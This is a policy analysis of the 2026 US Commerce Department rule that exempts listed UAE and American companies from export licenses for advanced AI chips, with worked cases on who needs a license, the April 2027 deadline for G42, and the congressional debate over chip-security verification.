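BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, removing it from D:4 and from D:3, a group that reflects concern about chemical and biological weapons. Under BIS's current enforcement of the license requirement for AI chips, that move would normally end the requirement. It would also make License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) available, which lets exporters ship many sensitive goods without individual licenses if they meet certification, notification and record-keeping conditions. For the UAE, BIS limited both benefits to recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR.

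| Recipient | Advanced AI chips | STA for other goods | Related bodies | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No license | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No license | No | Names G42 Cloud Technology but not other subsidiaries | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No license | Yes | Includes subsidiaries | None |

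BIS set no public limit on quantity, as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) noted. G42's November 2025 license had allowed at most the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Khazna is not on the list of named companies.

MGX is not on the list either. BIS wrote in the explanation before the legal text that it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. Morgan Lewis points out that this sentence authorizes nothing by itself. MGX still needs licenses, so BIS can attach security conditions to its chips.

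Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which could block applicants to the Validated End User program, has no stated role in these decisions. BIS did not describe a procedure for removing a company from the list.

The exemption's legal basis is awkward for the most powerful chips. The EAR covered stronger and weaker AI chips in separate paragraphs, and in July BIS added the exemption only to the paragraph on weaker chips, leaving the other, a remnant of the Diffusion Rule, unchanged. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes this but adds that the new list refers to both paragraphs and that BIS's explanation seems to treat them alike. An exporter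 of GB300s could therefore be fairly confident that the exemption applied.

BIS expected the whole rule to save exporters about 50 license applications a year and $950 in paperwork costs. These figures do not measure the lost oversight, because a single license can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Thermal cameras and the missing building standards

In the rule's only passage on building data centers, BIS wrote that the eight American companies and their subsidiaries may use STA to receive "security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras," and other controlled items for "data center buildouts." Thermal cameras detect heat, so guards can use them to spot intruders in the dark. The United States controls their export because armies use similar technology.

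The passage makes equipment easier to buy but does not require anyone to install it. It also helps the tenants more than the builder, because G42 and Core42 cannot use STA. For example, an exporter can use STA to ship Microsoft thermal cameras for the fence around a leased site if Microsoft's own guards will operate them. If Khazna's guards will operate them, Khazna is probably an end user, and the exporter would need a license or another exception.

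The rule sets no standards for walls, guards, network equipment, cooling controls, contractors or staff. It also does not require outside audits, regular reports on chips and customers, or the monitoring system that G42 has promised. BIS called the recipients "trusted entities" without publishing how it had assessed them. BIS will consider the "compliance capabilities and track record" of companies that apply later.

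According to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule. This also made a replacement for the detailed standards of January 2025 less likely. BIS may have private understandings with the companies on its list, but the July rule contains no construction requirements.

### Whether earlier license conditions still apply

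G42 received its first chips under a license with unpublished security and reporting requirements. Those requirements probably ended in July, because under BIS license rules, exporters and foreign consignees "are no longer bound by these conditions" once the licensed items can go to them without a license.

That provision applies to items already delivered as well as to future shipments. An older answer in BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* applies it to the Validated End User program. Under that answer, if a change to the control list removes the license requirement for an item, the old conditions also stop applying to the company's "ongoing use" of it. The comparison is not exact, because the July rule exempted particular recipients instead of reclassifying the chips. But the general provision covers any item that no longer needs a license, and BIS did not preserve the old conditions in the July rule.

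Some obligations remain:

- The chips are still subject to the EAR, so G42 would need a license to transfer its servers to an unlisted company in the UAE.
- BIS can still punish violations that happened before the conditions ended.
- Conditions continue for chips that would still need a license, such as those with an unlisted end user.
- Private contracts are unaffected, including Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42.

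If a license had barred Chinese nationals from a G42 server hall, G42 could probably now admit them without breaching that license. It might still have reason to refuse, because it has already paid for its security frameworks and may soon have to show BIS its compliance record again. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor in 2025 that the frameworks were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions."

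The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026), advised exporters to check whether they could restructure licensed shipments and pending applications under an exception. An exporter of chips for a listed company could withdraw its application before BIS had set any conditions.

### Five cases under the new test

An exporter can ship without a license only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. A company is an end user only if it both receives and uses the goods. Each case below concerns a shipment of GB300 servers to Abu Dhabi.

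#### A Microsoft subsidiary

If a wholly owned Emirati subsidiary of Microsoft orders servers, installs them in its own data hall and runs Azure on them, it is both the ultimate consignee and the end user. Microsoft's entry on the list covers the subsidiary, so the exporter needs no license. Azure's customers never receive a server, so on the plain wording they don't have to be on the list.

A joint venture's status is less certain because BIS did not define "subsidiary" in the new list. If Microsoft and G42 each owned half of a company, an exporter would be wise to ask BIS before shipping to it. Microsoft's minority stake in G42 does not make G42 a Microsoft subsidiary.

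#### G42 and an unlisted tenant

Suppose G42 buys the servers and an Emirati bank wants to use them. If the bank rents computing time over the internet, G42 receives and operates the machines, and the exemption probably applies. If G42 hands the servers over for the bank to run in its own locked room, the bank becomes an end user, and the exporter needs a license.

Many commercial arrangements fall between the two. G42 might keep the servers in its hall but give the bank exclusive control of them for three years. The bank would choose the software and hold the passwords, while G42's technicians replaced broken parts. The definition does not settle whether the bank has "received" the servers, and the exporter may not know the terms of the lease.

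#### Khazna as landlord

Khazna can own a building, supply its power and cooling, and lease the space to Microsoft without being on the list. Microsoft receives and uses the servers, so Khazna is neither the ultimate consignee nor an end user. BIS would not have to examine Khazna or its subcontractors before the chips arrived.

Khazna would, however, need approval if it received the servers for itself and ran them as a service. G42 owns most of Khazna, but G42's entry does not cover subsidiaries generally. It is less clear whether Khazna would need approval to buy servers for delivery to Microsoft. BIS wrote that purchasers and intermediate consignees need not be on the list for STA shipments, but it did not repeat this for license-free chips. The chip test names only the ultimate consignee and end users, so purchasers and intermediate consignees probably need not be listed for chips either.

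#### A government contractor

An Emirati ministry may receive chips for its own data center without a license. A private contractor that receives and operates the servers for the ministry needs its own approval. G42 has a separate entry, so it could do this work at least until April 2027.

A contractor that only maintains servers in the ministry's hall is a harder case because its technicians handle the machines. But the ministry uses them, so the contractor is probably not an end user and could work in the hall without approval. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and BIS did not specify whether "agencies" in the rule includes a department of the Abu Dhabi government.

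#### A customer with a Chinese parent

A Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary cannot buy the servers under the exemption because it is not on the list. It would need a license wherever it was located. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed it on May 31, 2026, after exporters had questioned it when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. TNW reports that US officials feared Chinese firms were buying advanced servers through overseas subsidiaries.

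BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that complete servers containing the chips fall under the same requirement. A license is also unlikely, because BIS adopted a presumption of denial for such companies, including those located outside China, in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026). In practice, the exporter has to trace who ultimately owns its customer, as Crowell & Moring advised in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS allowed "bona fide" data-center operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

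Renting the servers is different because the Chinese customer never receives them. In July, a license requirement could apply if an exporter knew the chips would train a model for a Chinese company and knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training a shopping assistant would not have met that test. Since November 19, BIS's remote-access rule has also required a license for chips that the exporter knows will serve large rentals to Chinese companies, though smaller rentals can still fall outside the rule.

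### The April 2027 deadline

G42's and Core42's approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. This date is in the published rule, and Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains it as 270 days after July 10. Some summaries give a different date, such as April 10 in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* by Egan, Leiter and colleagues.

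In its explanation, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, which implies that they would keep their approval if they did. But under the note attached to the list, the approval ends on April 6 in every case unless BIS gives notice. G42 would therefore be unwise to assume that completing a sale would preserve its approval.

The deadline stops new license-free deliveries but does not require G42 to return its chips. BIS also did not provide for the old license conditions to take effect again. G42 therefore has a reason to import as many chips as it can before April, perhaps before all the halls are ready. Servers in storage are easier to divert than servers in use, so inspectors should count the servers in the warehouse as well as those in the data center.

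BIS did not define "U.S. companies." Morrison Foerster reads the phrase as companies headquartered in the United States. Other definitions could depend on where the company is registered, who owns most of it, or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a new American holding company under Royal Group, G42's Emirati parent, would pass a registration test but fail a test based on majority ownership or the ultimate parent's headquarters.

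Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors," according to Just Security. TNW says Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had explored a majority sale, and that the report also mentioned the option of a new legal entity in the United States. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions. By early December, neither BIS nor G42 had publicly announced a sale or an extension.

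### What an American owner would change on site

A sale would affect the site only through what the new owner then did. Until the owner made changes, the same guards would staff the gate, the same contractors would maintain the chillers, and any equipment hidden in a wall would still be there.

An American majority shareholder could appoint managers who choose contractors, open the purchasing records and pay for independent inspections. US authorities could also demand documents from the parent company more easily, and penalize it if it helped to break export rules. These powers would be an improvement on asking an Emirati company to cooperate. They would be weaker if the new owners were passive investors and Sheikh Tahnoon's appointees still ran the company.

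If American investors bought control of G42 while it kept its majority stake in Khazna, they would indirectly control Khazna too. If G42 first transferred Khazna to another Emirati company, the investors would control G42, the tenant, but not Khazna, the builder and landlord. G42 has made a transfer of this kind before, when Lunate took over its China fund, so BIS has reason to examine the whole group before it accepts G42 as American.

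BIS could then extend the exemption much further by moving G42 into Microsoft's category. The entries for American companies cover all their subsidiaries and let them use STA, so Khazna could receive chips and controlled security equipment without applying in its own name. BIS could ask for something in return, such as a public construction standard or access to Khazna's contractor records.

### The dispute over the rule

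Just Security criticized the exemption partly because it ended limits on Chinese customers that had existed only in licenses, such as the reported ban on training Chinese models at Microsoft's UAE site. The criticism applied most strongly between July 10 and November 19, when the recipients generally needed no license to do ordinary commercial work for Chinese companies. Microsoft and G42 still had private commitments to each other, and there is no public evidence that a Chinese company exploited the gap. The November rule has since closed much of that gap for large customers.

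The loss of leverage is a more lasting problem. Just Security found no new Emirati commitments on security and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It also thought Washington would find it harder to protect model weights with less visibility and legal authority. Before July, BIS could have refused G42's next license if an inspector found an unexplained cable. Now BIS would have to change the list, impose a new restriction or wait for April. The April deadline gives BIS some influence over G42, but the American companies on the list have no deadline.

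Other objections concern President Trump's family. Four days before his 2025 inauguration, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, according to Il Foglio. MGX later used the company's digital currency, USD1, for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cited a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent yield on the $2 billion would produce $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

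Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the July decision "corrupt." She also called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. At a February hearing, Jacob Helberg of the State Department had rejected the suggestion that the UAE bought access to chips, arguing that the United States wanted to export them anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

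The business ties are well documented, but no public evidence shows that they caused the exemption. They still make it harder for BIS to defend its secrecy. If BIS published the security tests that G42 passed, Congress could compare them with the tests for other companies. Without that information, outsiders have to take the agency's word that it chose G42 on its merits.

The administration justifies the exemptions by citing the UAE's record as a partner and the controls that remain. Listed companies are still subject to the EAR's restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users, and BIS still has an export control officer in the country. Both controls help prevent diversion, but neither sets a rule for cabling contractors.

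Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, who now runs Core42, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it. A reasonable argument for his view is that a short list concentrates chips in companies that Washington knows and that have a strong interest in staying on the list. But that interest protects a site only if someone would notice a problem there, and the rule added no inspections.

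### Nvidia, Congress and the outlook in December 2026

American companies continued to sign deals in Abu Dhabi. In early November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements there, covering uses of AI from government permits to investments by the state fund Mubadala, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia later that month raised doubts about the supply of chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing Gulf deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive but might slow. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but announce fewer new ones. Nvidia does not need a US license to supply G42 before April, but if it reduces or delays deliveries, G42 may receive fewer chips before its exemption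 expires.

Congress could affect the Gulf more directly. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip-control bills to the annual defense act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last that three such bills needed to join the package. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. That act is aimed at China, but lawmakers were also negotiating a bill that could cover chips already exempt from licensing in the UAE.

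That bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify whether exported chips had gone to a prohibited destination. A House committee's March 2026 version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including location checks and periodic audits at the approved site. Rehman (2026) objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating items before the auditors arrived. In the UAE, G42 could know the date of a visit months ahead.

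The March version applies to chips going to any foreign country, whether or not the exporter needs a license. If the defense act keeps that wording, Microsoft and G42 would have to meet a chip-security requirement despite their license exemptions. An auditor in Abu Dhabi could then count the servers, but would need separate authority to ask who built the data hall.
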